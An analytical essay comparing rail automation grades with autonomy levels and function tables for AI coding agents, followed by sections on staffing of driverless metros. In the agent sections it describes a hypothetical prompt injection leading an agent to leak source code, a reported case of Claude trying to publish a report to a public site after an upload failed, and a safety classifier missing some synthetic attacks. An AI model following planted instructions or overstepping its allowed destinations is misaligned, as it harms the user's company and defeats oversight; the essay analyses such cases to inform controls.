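*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) sets out a plan for an AI assistant in the control rooms of the French electricity grid. Operators there watch dozens of screens, reroute power between lines and adjust generation to prevent blackouts. The assistant would point out problems and recommend responses, but the operators would still make the final decisions. The researchers thought GOA2 was the closest rail grade, since the system drives the train while a person stays in the cab.

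They moved away from it because the grades describe automation from the engineer's point of view, and they wanted to start from the operator's. The assistant and the operator would constantly exchange information, and several operators would act on the same grid at once. A grade describes neither kind of teamwork. They also worried that operators who relied on recommendations would gradually lose their expertise.

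Some of this criticism applies to the names of the grades rather than to the function table. Marot and colleagues reproduce a list of five titles from the International Association of Public Transport, such as "Semi-automatic operation". A function table could at least show that software proposes a response and a person chooses it. But it couldn't show whether the person understands the proposal, so the objection about teamwork still mostly applies.

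*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) derives five levels from four kinds of authority that an AI agent may have.

| Level | Carry out a task | Divide it into smaller tasks | Start new tasks | Change how the team works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0. Passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| AL1. Suggestive assistant | Only suggests | No | No | No |
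| AL2. Delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No |
| AL3. Proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AL4. Autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Granting or withholding each of four kinds of authority gives 16 combinations, and the levels use four of them. AL0 and AL1 differ only in whether the agent makes suggestions. A coding agent that splits each request into subtasks but never starts a task on its own has no obvious level, unless its subtasks count as new tasks, as the description of AL3 seems to imply.

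Hasan and colleagues call the four authorities a complete description of how independently an agent operates. This seems too strong, because all four are about doing or organising the work. None is the authority to check the result, stop the agent or repair damage. Their wider model can include some of this, for example through a rule that requires human approval before software goes live.

The paper's most useful finding is that one agent can have several levels. It describes a tool in which AI agents act as a product owner, a developer and a quality specialist. The developer and quality agents are at AL1 when they send suggestions to the product owner agent, and at AL2 when each writes its own ranking of what to build first. The analysis covers a single tool, and nobody has tested whether other people would assign the same levels.

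### A table for one coding agent

The table in this section is only an illustration, and no company or standards body uses it. It has functions as rows, as in the rail standards, but four possible holders instead of two:

- the model that does the task
- the fixed software around it, such as a sandbox or a list of blocked websites
- the immediate user
- central staff, such as a security team, who oversee many agents from somewhere else, as a rail control centre oversees many trains

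The holder is whoever performs the function in normal operation. Software counts as the holder only if the user can't switch it off or overrule it during a task. Otherwise the software is the user's tool, and the user is the holder. Other rules are possible, but the table needs a single rule. The rail table is harder to read because it uses X for responsibility and S for performance.

The two deployments below both use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In deployment A, a developer runs it on a laptop with the usual settings for a project under version control, which keeps a history of saved changes. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can then edit files and run commands inside the project's folder, but must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. The operating system enforces these limits, though the user can approve exceptions and change the settings.

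Deployment B resembles how OpenAI (2026) runs Codex internally. Administrators set limits that users can't override, including a list of blocked websites, and Codex sends records of its activity to the company's security team. OpenAI uses a second AI model to review many approval requests, but in Deployment B they all go to the user, so that the deployments have the same level.

| Function | Example | Deployment A | Deployment B |
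|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Ask for a bug to be fixed | User | User |
| Plan | Choose which files to change | Model | Model |
| Act through tools | Edit the files and run tests | Model | Model |
| Enforce limits | Keep the agent off a forbidden website | User | Fixed software |
| Watch for side effects | Notice that a file has disappeared | User | User |
| Release irreversible actions | Approve an upload | User | User |
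| Check results | Review the finished fix | User | User |
| Start and stop | Interrupt the agent | User | User |
| Monitor the agent's state | Notice that it is stuck | User | User |
| Handle incidents | Respond to a data leak | User | Central staff |

Both deployments are at level 4 on Feng's scale, because the user's main role during the task is to approve consequential actions. They would also share a level on Reavis's scale, probably level 3.

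Suppose a file in the project contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by trying to post the company's source code on a public text-sharing site.

In deployment A, Codex asks the user for network access. If the user approves the request without reading it, the code becomes public. Codex doesn't export activity records by default, so nobody else might find out.

In deployment B, the user can approve requests to unfamiliar websites but not to blocked ones. OpenAI's published settings block the text-sharing site pastebin.com, so the upload would fail there. If the company's security software then raised an alert, the security team could look up the original request, what the agent did and who approved it.

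The table is less informative about irreversible actions. The entry "User" is accurate only for actions that cross the boundary, because in both deployments the agent can delete a file inside the project folder without asking. Codex protects earlier versions by making the folder that holds the project's saved history read-only, but work not saved there could be lost.

### The model as driver and the software as protection

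In the agent table, the model is like automatic train operation, and the fixed software is like automatic train protection. The model works towards the goal, while the software can enforce limits without information about the goal.

The analogy works well for a sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes boundaries that someone defines in advance and the operating system enforces, so a sandbox can restrict a command that nobody has reviewed.

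Some of the software also fails safe. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks an action if it sends the action to a server for review and gets no verdict. Codex does the same when its automatic reviewer fails or takes too long.

But protection is much easier to define for a train. Engineers can calculate a train's highest safe speed, but there is no similar formula for the safety of a command. Train protection that works properly also prevents a whole type of accident. A sandbox that works properly may only limit where an accident happens, because it can keep an agent inside a folder without stopping it from deleting the wrong file there.

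A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox constrains only shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, and isn't enough by itself for fully unattended work. For that, Anthropic suggests running Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, which isolates the whole agent.

Codex has a different gap. It always needs approval for actions that an outside app labels as destructive, but that rule works only if whoever built the app labelled its actions correctly.

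The analogy also depends on who can change the limits. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. Anthropic says Claude Code similarly gives an organisation's settings precedence over a user's. Limits that an administrator has fixed are reasonably close to train protection, but in deployment A the "driver" can turn the protection off.

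### Telling deployments apart

A fair comparison would describe the same agents with a level and with a function table, then see which description worked better. No published study seems to have done this, so the evidence comes from studies with other purposes and is stronger on some points than others.

The two Codex deployments show that a table can separate systems that share a level, but they were chosen to make that point. Cihon, Stein and colleagues provide a better test in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025). They read the source code of ten applications that use AutoGen, a software framework for building agents, and rated each one as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, including how often it consults the user and what actions it can take.

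Seven of the ten never consult the user, so a scale based only on user involvement would group them together. But they have five different profiles across the five attributes. For example, Composio runs its agents in an order the developer has fixed, whereas Letta sets no limit on how long its agents can interact.

Levels can also be too vague to distinguish products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and applied Feng's levels to them. Most agents covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent was at levels 2 to 4, which doesn't show whether the user is planning the work with the agent or just approving purchases. HubSpot's business agents were at levels 1 to 3 while someone was designing them and level 5 once they were running.

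The index has separate entries for approvals, monitoring and stop controls, much like the rows of a function table. These entries show that HubSpot's product was one of four that ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Feng's level 5 requires an off switch, so a reader who saw only "level 5" might assume that somebody could turn the product off.

A function table also doesn't show what an agent can affect. Two agents could have identical entries even if one could only edit a draft and the other could spend a company's money. Cihon and colleagues rate actions and environment separately for this reason, and Safin and Balta have a whole scale for these differences. The illustrative table would need an extra column listing the tools and accounts each agent can use.

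### Agreement between raters

A function table isn't much use if two people fill it in differently for the same agent. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Agreement between raters on levels varies widely. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), three raters sorted developers' views on how much autonomy they would accept from AI into five levels, with very high agreement (alpha = 0.93). In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts judged what level of human agency was feasible for various work tasks, with at least two experts per task, and their alpha was only 0.511.

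The gap probably comes more from what people were rating than from the scales. Sorting a developer's stated preference is easier than predicting how much a job will need a person. Nobody in either study graded a working agent.

Cihon and colleagues came closer to this by having three researchers rate actual software. The raters' overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64, but it varied a lot between attributes.

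| Attribute | What the researchers rated | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | How tightly the developer controls exchanges between agents | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | How often the agents consult the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Which computers and networks the agents can reach | 0.60 |
| Observability | How well a user can see what the agents are doing | 0.47 |
| Actions | Whether the agents can run any code or only preset tools | 0.30 |

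The researchers agreed least about actions because application developers can add tools that don't appear in AutoGen's own settings. They had trouble with observability because it was hard to distinguish records that help a developer from information a user could act on.

Even an agreed rating can be debatable. Cihon and colleagues note that Dream Team, one of the ten applications, has one sub-agent that needs a person and others that don't. Their scoring guide puts mixed cases in the middle category, but their results table puts Dream Team in the highest. When a team of agents gets a single entry, someone has to choose which agent the entry describes.

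The illustrative table would have the same problem. In deployment B, the entry for "watch for side effects" is "User" because the security team sees only what triggers an alert. Another rater could reasonably enter "Central staff", arguing that alerts are how a company watches for side effects.

More rows also create more chances to disagree. If two raters agree on each row 90% of the time, independently of the other rows, they would produce identical ten-row tables only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But they could see which rows they disagreed about and discuss those, whereas two raters who choose level 3 and level 4 may have to compare all their reasoning to find out why.

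In the 2025 index, a second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries, and only 37 had discrepancies. The second annotator checked existing answers rather than answering independently, so the low count is weaker evidence of reliability. It still suggests that a team can maintain a long list of separate entries, at least when it relies on public documents and detailed instructions.

None of this settles whether tables or levels would produce more agreement.

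### What an auditor could check

Feng and colleagues propose a test that could check a company's claim that its agent is at level 4. The test adds help from a user until the agent succeeds. They acknowledge that it could be expensive. Establishing that an agent is at level 1 would take five rounds.

Parts of a function table are easier to check. Codex's activity records, if a company turns them on, show which sandbox and approval policy applied at the start of a conversation. They also show whether each later use of a tool was approved or denied, and whether by the settings or by the user. An auditor could use these records to check two rows for deployment B, "enforce limits" and "release irreversible actions".

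Other rows leave much less evidence. A record can show that the user approved an upload, but not that the user read the request. The company may have named someone to "Watch for side effects" who doesn't actually do it. An outsider would find it difficult to audit Deployment A at all, since its records stay on the developer's laptop unless the developer changes the default.

An auditor with the source code can learn something about an agent without running it, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of it doing damage during the test. Cihon and colleagues designed their method for this, but they also found that Composio overrode AutoGen's default of running code inside a protected container. An auditor who knew only AutoGen's defaults would have got that table entry wrong, so the table has to describe a particular deployment rather than the product.

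Public information will leave gaps in a function table. Staufer and colleagues found nothing for 227 of their 1,350 entries, and for many business agents they couldn't tell whether anyone could monitor an individual run. They contacted all the developers but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A table would at least show these gaps, whereas a level can look complete even when nobody knows who is monitoring the agent.

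### Changes during a task

In Claude Code, a user can change who approves actions by pressing Shift+Tab. Pressing it once in Manual mode lets the user review file changes afterwards instead of approving each one first. Switching to auto mode, which hands approvals to a classifier, requires no confirmation.

Users sometimes change an agent's mode as part of another decision. In plan mode, the model researches a problem and writes a plan, but usually can't edit the project until the user approves the plan. The user can accept the plan and switch to auto mode with a single answer, which settles what the agent will do and removes the user from most later approvals.

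Auto mode can also hand approvals back to the user after repeated blocks. An automatic train has to brake if nobody acknowledges a similar handover, whereas a coding agent can wait for an answer.

If the user switches modes during a session, neither a single level nor a single function table will be right for the whole session. But comparing the tables for the two modes shows that most functions stay with whoever had them before, which isn't obvious from a change of level. When the user switches from Manual to auto mode, "release irreversible actions" passes from the user to the classifier, but the user still sets the goal and checks the result.

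The simplest solution would be one table for each mode, with a list of the events that switch the agent between modes. Marking the entries that can't change during a task would also help. In deployment B, the blocked websites stay blocked whatever the user does. Claude Code's rules for denying specific actions apply in every mode, even the one that bypasses almost all other checks.

A rail-style function table works when a product has a few defined modes. It would be less practical for the agents that Hasan and colleagues imagine, which could reorganise their own teams. At AL4, an agent can change who takes part and which rules apply, so its normal work could make the table out of date. Software would then have to update the table continuously, and people would mostly consult it after something had gone wrong.

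### Open environments, overlapping functions and AI supervisors

Railways could agree on twelve functions because they knew from long experience what running trains involved. An AI agent may meet situations that nobody listed. For example, an agent that browses the web may reach websites whose owners don't want it there. Staufer and colleagues found that 16 of the 30 agents had no clear public statement about how they handled such websites. The illustrative table has no row for this, and the website's owner isn't among the four holders.

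No function table could cover every situation, but broad rows can cover some unexpected ones. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A row for enforcing limits would cover this case without a separate row for choosing a substitute website.

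Functions can also be hard to separate. A model often plans and acts in the same process, since the result of each command affects what it does next. If the model is responsible for both, separate rows may add little. Dekker and Woods would also expect the work to change once a machine took over part of it, so a row that made sense before might not make sense afterwards.

Still, people seem to treat plans and actions differently. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Many of those requests are for routine, harmless commands, so the low rate doesn't show that people are careless about actions. The gap does suggest that approving a plan and approving a command are different tasks, and a table with a single "approval" row would hide the difference.

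AI supervisors cause a more serious problem, because they don't fit any of the four categories of holder. Suppose the classifier in Claude Code approves an irreversible action. If the entry is "Model", it looks as if the agent approved its own action. If the entry is "Fixed software", the classifier looks as predictable as a list of blocked websites, which it isn't. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks designed to get past it, though Anthropic warns against treating this as the rate in ordinary use.

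Adding a fifth holder, a reviewing model, would solve this, but the table still wouldn't show how independent the reviewer is. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. If that model isn't available, it usually falls back to the model doing the task. A weakness that led the agent to propose a bad command might then also lead the reviewer to accept it, even though the reviewer has different instructions.

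A person and an AI system share some functions. When OpenAI's security software reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI agent examines the records and passes its analysis to the security team, so the entry for incidents would have to be "Reviewing model and central staff". The rail table has a similar shared entry for emergencies at GOA4.

These changes would make the table longer, but they would give it an advantage over Feng's levels, which treat human and AI users alike. If a company replaced a human approver with a reviewing model, the agent could stay at Feng's level 4, but the entry in the table would change from "User" to "Reviewing model".

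### Why the patterns would need names

Ten functions with four possible holders give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 allocations. Adding the reviewing model as a fifth holder increases this to 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. Excluding the obviously bad allocations doesn't help much. With four holders, if the model could never enforce its own limits, release irreversible actions, start and stop itself or handle incidents, there would still be 4⁶ × 3⁴ = 331,776 allocations.

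Writing a separate policy for each of these, or comparing hundreds of agents row by row, would be impractical, so people would need names for the common patterns, as railways do. But rail can use numbers because its functions pass from staff to the system in a roughly fixed order, and deployments A and B have no such order. Moving from A to B takes two functions away from the user, giving one to software and the other to different people, so calling B "higher" would be misleading. Another company might centralise incident handling while leaving the limits to each user.

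The names would therefore have to describe arrangements rather than steps. Deployment A might be "user-supervised" and B "centrally managed". A third arrangement might cover the business agents in the 2025 index that start when an email arrives or a database changes, and then work without human involvement. Fixed software would start these agents, and their goal would come from instructions somebody wrote weeks earlier.

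The number of patterns may be manageable, because products of the same type seem to divide the work in similar ways. In the index, chat assistants mostly had low levels of autonomy and browser agents had high ones, while business agents had low levels during design and higher ones in use. To find out whether a handful of names would be enough, researchers would have to fill in tables for many real deployments, including private ones, and count which combinations recur. Until someone does this, a company that wants a simple rule about which agents need extra review will probably still write it in terms of levels, even if it uses a table to record what each agent's users and security staff do.

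## What do staff do on trains that can drive themselves?

The Docklands Light Railway (DLR), which opened in 1987, is nominally a GOA3 line, but its designers made it capable of running at GOA4, with no staff on board, according to the Office of Rail and Road. Every train still has an attendant. Accidents and near misses on the line show fairly precisely what the attendant contributes. Metros in Paris and Copenhagen are examples of what a railway needs in order to run without one.

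### An ordinary stop

A central computer controls the trains on the Docklands Light Railway. In normal running, a person is needed only to close the doors, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station on the Docklands Light Railway* (2017).

When a train arrives, the computer checks that it has stopped in the right place and enables the doors on the platform side. Passengers open them with push buttons. The attendant decides when to close them and normally does so from a panel beside one of the doors. The panel can close all the other doors first, so the attendant can look along the train from the open one before closing it. The train leaves once its systems detect that every door is closed and locked.

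The rail table has a single row for door control. On the DLR, a computer determines whether the doors may open, a person decides when they close, and a sensor partly reopens a door if it detects something in the way.

The attendant's other duties depend on how well everything is working. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010) describes most of the duties below.

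| Situation | What the attendant does |
|---|---|
| Every stop | Checks and closes the doors |
| Between stops | Checks tickets and helps passengers |
| Controllers expect trouble | Sits at the front, ready to drive |
| Automatic driving fails but protection still works | Drives by hand, and the system brakes if the train goes too fast or has no route |
| Signalling fails completely | Drives at up to 20 km/h with limited protection, when a controller authorises it |

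The DLR has no dedicated station staff, so the attendant may be the only employee a passenger meets. But the attendant has to close the doors at every stop, and so can hardly go to the station entrance to meet a passenger who needs help. TfL says the DLR can't offer the help that Underground passengers can get without booking because it lacks station staff. In May 2024, TfL began a six-month trial in which passengers could book a member of staff other than the attendant to accompany them.

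### The train that left without its attendant

At about 09:45 on 30 October 2007, an attendant stepped off a train at West India Quay, the doors closed, and the train left without her. It stopped at the next station, Westferry, where passengers could get off. An attendant met the train there, and it carried on to Bank with nobody hurt.

The incident shows that the driving didn't depend on her. The train started, kept to its route and stopped in the right place with no staff aboard. But it was a single trip between neighbouring stations, and nothing else went wrong. If the train had broken down halfway or a passenger had collapsed, no employee would have been on board to help.

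The train also left without her final check of the doors, the one safety task that normally needs a person. The harmless outcome is very weak evidence of how much that check matters, because usually nothing is caught in the doors. If they trapped something undetected on one departure in 100,000, a train that left without a check would still have a 99.999% chance of leaving without incident.

The railway told the website Londonist that attendants were there "to provide information, assistance and to carry out revenue duties", but did not mention that they also operate the doors. It also said that the control centre could take control of any train at any point between stations, and that passengers had never been at risk.

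### An attendant who couldn't see the door

On 6 February 2017, a door on a DLR train at Bank closed on the drawstring of a passenger's coat. She couldn't pull it free, and had got only one arm out of the coat when the train moved off, four seconds after the door closed. The train pulled the coat off her other arm and dragged it into the tunnel. She was distressed but unhurt.

The sensor should have been able to detect a block 30 mm wide and 60 mm deep. In the investigators' tests, it did better than that with rigid objects, detecting a steel ruler 1 mm thick. But it missed thin, flexible things such as string and fabric, which bent around the rubber door seals.

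The attendant missed the string as well. He believed the train had a fault, so he was closing the doors from the driving position at the front, where he had to rely on screens. Data recorders showed no sign of a fault, and the operator allowed closing the doors from there only in certain circumstances, none of which applied. The screens didn't show the leading door, where the passenger was standing, because a camera was badly angled.

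The operator had known about the problem with the screens for three months, since its own audit recorded it in November 2016. A technician responded by resetting the monitor, but had no authority to move the camera, which belonged to London Underground. The operator still marked the defect as closed.

In the rail table, this departure would have an X for checking that it was safe to start. The attendant responsible for that check was aboard, qualified and had more than ten years' experience, but couldn't see the relevant door.

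The investigators repeated an earlier warning that a final look at the doors is vital, because sensors can miss small objects. The operator then told attendants at Bank to close the doors only from the panels beside them.

The investigators also wanted the railway to make trapped clothing easier to pull out. In their tests, freeing fabric from a DLR door took more than 200 newtons, whereas London Underground's limit in similar tests was 90 newtons. Better door seals would protect passengers even when staff weren't watching.

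Having a driver doesn't solve the problem either. The investigators list three London Underground accidents between 2007 and 2015 in which trains with drivers dragged passengers whose clothes had caught in the doors.

### Driving by hand when the signalling fails

On the morning of 10 March 2009, major signalling failures forced attendants to drive every DLR train by hand for an hour. Only 6 of the usual 30 trains were in use. Without attendants aboard, the railway would have had to find a driver for each train or run no service.

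More failures followed near West India Quay, this time in axle counters, which count wheels to detect whether a section of track is occupied. At 10:00 one of these faults made a train with 80 passengers brake automatically. A controller authorised the attendant to drive on manually in the mode with limited protection. The train ran through points set for another route at about 10 km/h and derailed, but nobody was hurt.

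The controller should have locked the points in position first. He assumed that the train was standing on a section of track that would stop them from moving, but it was on the section before. The attendant's instructions were to stop at any unlit indicator and to check the points before crossing them. He missed the unlit indicator, partly because it was hard to see, and didn't notice that the points were wrong.

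Staff at the control centre noticed too late. The controller was on a call giving instructions to another train, and had to hang up and redial before he could warn the attendant. His display was also four or five seconds behind events. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch thought it unrealistic to expect controllers to watch every train movement.

This qualifies the railway's reassurance in 2007, because even if a control centre can take over any train, somebody first has to notice that the train needs it.

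Sometimes a controller does notice. Six weeks later, an attendant was driving another train by hand on the same route. The controller had locked the points correctly, but the software released them as the train approached. The control centre hadn't known it was designed to do this. The controller cut the power, and the train stopped before it reached the points.

Manual driving is therefore part of the attendant's job, but it often happens when the automatic protection is weakest. This was already known in 2009. Two trains had collided at the same points in 1991, one of them under manual control in the same mode. The collision report described this way of running trains as a significant factor in the DLR's safety and recommended that managers reduce the need for it.

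### Work that isn't in the job description

*Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) studied metro drivers in Helsinki, when the city was planning to replace them in 2014 with full automation. Besides driving and operating the doors, the drivers anticipated, interpreted and reacted to events around the train. They were also an important link between other people in the metro system. It concluded that automation could reduce the quality of service and raise safety issues if nobody took over this work.

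The evidence shows that the work exists, but not how much it matters. An earlier paper from the project, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), reports interviews with 12 people and observations of four, all chosen by the metro organisation. Neither study could compare the metro with and without drivers. There has been no such comparison in Helsinki since, and the city's transport operator, Kaupunkiliikenne, still offers paid training for metro drivers on its recruitment page, *Become a driver*.

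The Office of Rail and Road gives similar examples of what a driver's presence deals with indirectly. A driver may notice track defects, other damage to the railway or severe weather, and staff on the train can respond to how passengers behave. The regulator suggests using sensors on the train or cameras at critical places instead, provided the result is at least as good.

Paris had to find a substitute for the driver's vigilance when it automated Metro Line 1. At curved platforms, passengers can fall into the gap beside the train. The new platform doors added the danger that someone could get stuck between them and the train. On an ordinary line, the driver watches for both dangers, according to *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012). Churchill directed the project for the operator, RATP.

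RATP installed three kinds of equipment to replace what a driver's job description called "watch the platform". It fitted a rubber-toothed step 20 cm below the platform edge to stop people falling further. Where there was too much space between the train doors and the platform doors, it installed a bar that a trapped passenger could use to unlock the platform doors. It also added laser sensors at the ends of the platforms at Bastille, where some gaps were very large.

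### What the regulator expects instead of staff

The Office of Rail and Road's guidance on GOA4 includes a replacement for most of what an attendant or driver would do.

| With staff on board | Without them |
|---|---|
| Passengers can talk to someone | Two-way voice contact with a controller from every carriage, and an automatic alert if it fails |
| Someone may see an obstacle | Detectors that can stop the train and look further ahead as it speeds up |
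| Someone may notice slippery rails or a derailment | Automatic detection that alerts the control centre |
| Staff can lead an evacuation | A prepared plan, with timings, that works anywhere on the line |
| Staff can check for passengers left behind at the terminus | A thorough check before the train goes to a depot or siding |
| Staff can drive a train that has failed | An authorised driver who boards it, a remote driver or a recovery train |

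The guidance calls for obstacle detection only where it is necessary for safety and "so far as is reasonably practicable", so it is less absolute than it appears in the table. The quoted phrase is standard in British safety law and allows an operator to weigh the risk against the cost and difficulty of reducing it.

The evacuation plan must be "at least as effective" as having staff on board at keeping control and getting people out promptly. This is hard to achieve because an attendant is already there when the train stops. Passengers on an unattended train may open the doors themselves and climb down onto the track. If they try, the train must make an emergency stop, the electricity must go off, and controllers or the system must be able to stop other approaching trains.

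The operator must also replace the driver's view of the line. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, the operator must send a train along the whole route before passengers can travel on unattended trains again. If this is an empty GOA4 train, it has to go slowly enough to stop before hitting anything its sensors detect.

Many of these arrangements still depend on people, so a railway that takes staff off its trains has to employ some of them elsewhere.

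### Where the staff went in Copenhagen and Paris

Copenhagen's metro has been driverless since it opened in 2002. By 2014 it had about 90 stewards and 30 control room staff, according to *Copenhagen Metro* (Cox, 2014). Cox was operations manager at the company that developed the metro. Each steward patrolled about three stations, checking tickets and helping passengers, and had to be able to reach an incident in under ten minutes.

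The 22 stations made up seven or eight such patrol areas, and the fleet had 34 trains. If each area had one steward, this took far fewer people than putting one on every train, though an area may have had more than one at busy times.

When the metro opened, managers put stewards on the trains to reassure passengers that someone could deal with a failure quickly. The stewards moved to the stations as the trains became more reliable.

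Paris did something similar. By February 2012, with Line 1 partly converted, 16 line assistants and 42 operations supervisors had joined the staff who dealt with incidents, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a presentation to the region's transport authority. RATP was moving the drivers to other lines as automatic trains replaced theirs.

Spencer (2018) reports in *Keeping people on track is RATP's raison d'etre* that by 2018, Line 1 ran up to 49 trains at peak times, with seven supervisors out on the line. Another three ran the control centre, where a fourth person gave passengers information. If a train's doors failed, a supervisor went to it and either drove it by hand or got the passengers off and sent it away automatically. The line's director said the disruption lasted ten minutes.

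These figures leave out station and maintenance staff, so they don't give the total saving. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) looked at 23 lines and estimates that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The saving in wages depended on whether the remaining staff were paid more. Lines capable of unattended operation also cost more to build, though two metros estimated an annual return of 10% to 15%.

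Some metros give up part of that saving by keeping an attendant on every train, for example to provide customer service, even though their lines meet the requirements for GoA4. *Unattended Train Operation*, Community of Metros' summary of research at Imperial College London, calls this "Attended GoA4" and contrasts it with the DLR, where attendants have to close the doors.

### Did service improve?

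Line 1 offers a rare chance to compare a busy metro before and after it lost its drivers, but the comparison is poor.

It delivered 92.8% of its planned peak service in 2009 and 91.5% in both 2010 and 2011. In November 2011, automatic trains started carrying passengers alongside trains with drivers. Peak service was only 79.1% of plan that month but recovered to 91.1% by the fourth week of January.

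The later figures are less precise. In 2025, Line 6 was the only Paris metro line below 90%, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Confirmation de l'amélioration de la ponctualité sur le réseau francilien* (2026). Line 1 must have reached at least 90%, which could be a large improvement on 2009 or none at all. The measure may also have changed.

Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that removing the drivers had caused it, because RATP also installed platform doors, bought new trains, and renewed the signalling, track and power supply. Before the conversion, people blocking doors or getting onto the tracks caused 72% of the delays on Line 1, according to Churchill. Platform doors considerably reduce these incidents and don't require driverless trains. RATP first tested the doors on Line 13, which had drivers.

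A metro doesn't need to be driverless to be punctual. Line 9 still has drivers, and its punctuality was 100% from January to April 2026, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Les résultats de ponctualité des lignes / axes RATP et Transilien* (2026).

The Copenhagen Metro has always been driverless, so its service can't be compared with an earlier period with drivers. Cox reported in 2014 that the metro was achieving over 98.5% of its planned service. The figure was 99.3% in 2025, according to *Operational stability of the Copenhagen Metro* (2025), a web page from the metro's owner, Metroselskabet. This figure compares actual departures with planned ones, so it doesn't count a reduced timetable during track work as a disruption.

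In the metros that Cohen and colleagues studied, limited data suggested that automated lines were more reliable. Many automated lines are newer, which could explain some of the difference.

The length and frequency of delays may matter as much as the total. During the months when Line 1 ran both conventional and automatic trains, delays on the conventional system were usually short but frequent, while those on the automatic system were usually long but very rare, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012). The automatic system was new, so its faults may have become easier to fix over time. But one would also expect long delays if somebody has to travel to the train.

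Automation has a clearer advantage when demand changes suddenly. On the evening of 9 January 2012, an incident on a parallel suburban line sent extra passengers to Line 1, which ran 32 trains instead of the planned 16 without needing 16 more drivers.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. Churchill credits the platform doors with helping to prevent falls and suicides, so fewer deaths after the conversion wouldn't show that trains were safer without drivers. A fair comparison would need similar lines with platform doors, some with drivers and some without.

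### Which jobs can move, and at what cost

| Job on board | Where it can go | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final check of the doors | Equipment on the train and platform | Installation at every station, and false alarms |
| Talking to passengers in an emergency | Control centre | Reliable voice links and enough people to answer |
| Driving a failed train | Staff along the line or a remote driver | Longer delays, or remote driving equipment |
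| Evacuation and physical help | Staff along the line | Time to reach the train |
| Noticing defects and bad weather | Sensors, cameras and inspection trains | Finding out what drivers used to notice |
| Tickets and everyday help | Stations | Station staff |

Talking to passengers is the easiest of these tasks to move to the control centre, because one controller can speak to people on any train. This works less well when many trains stop at once, and the 2009 derailment shows how a call to one train can delay a warning to another.

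Remote driving could also move some of the work there. Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) found that remote driving could save a lot of time in some situations, since drivers wouldn't have to travel to the train. In other situations, it needed extra staff, or investment where workers still set the points by hand.

A controller can't carry a passenger or lead people along a dark tunnel, so someone has to be close enough to help. Copenhagen's ten-minute limit is a reasonable indication of what a well-staffed metro can achieve. Ten minutes may be fine for a jammed door, but not for a fire.

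Equipment at stations could check the doors instead of staff on the train, but even good equipment has drawbacks. In Copenhagen, false alarms from detectors at the above-ground stations stopped trains so often that the metro decided to replace the detectors with platform gates at 12 stations. The DLR's trains can already drive themselves between its 45 stations, but the sensor that missed a drawstring at Bank wouldn't be enough to let them depart unattended.

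## When are train crews kept for reasons other than capability?

New York's 7 and L trains can drive themselves, but each carries an operator and a conductor. Reinvent Albany's *Please veto A4873/S4091, prohibiting MTA use of one-person train operation* (2025), a letter from four civic and business groups, treats this as a waste of money. It may be, but the conductor's main job is to work the doors, which automatic driving doesn't do. Four questions help identify why a railway keeps someone on a train.

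| Question | Answer that suggests the person does necessary work | Answer that suggests another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who requires the person? | Engineers or a safety regulator, after assessing the risks | A legislature, a union contract or nervous managers |
| What reason do they give? | A specific task | Jobs, reassurance, or having someone to hold responsible |
| Do comparable lines run safely without one? | No | Yes |
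| Does the duty survive when a machine takes over the task? | No | Yes |

No single answer is conclusive. Politicians can be right about safety, and a union can sincerely believe in a rule that also protects its members' jobs. A line that runs without a guard may have straighter platforms. A post that still exists after its original task has gone may have picked up other tasks.

The New York subway's early history illustrates the last question fairly clearly. Conductors worked the doors by hand on the first trains, so every car needed one. Effective Transit Alliance's *Impeding Progress, Costing Riders* reports that new equipment let one person work all the doors in the 1920s, and that the whole system had changed to crews of two by the 1930s. The subway cut the extra posts once a machine could do the work, so the work was probably the main reason for them.

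### New York's second crew member

The current dispute in New York is about the conductor, not driverless trains. In one-person operation, the operator stays in the cab and also takes over the doors and announcements. The rail grades don't distinguish this from two-person operation, because they don't record how many staff share the X entries.

In 2025 the New York legislature passed a bill requiring a conductor on any subway train with more than two cars attached to the engine. The vote was 144–0 in the Assembly and 57–2 in the Senate (Lassen, 2025, *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*). *Senate Bill S4091* (New York State Senate, 2025) lists earlier versions in every session since 2009, and the Effective Transit Alliance, which campaigned against the bill, traces it back to 1995.

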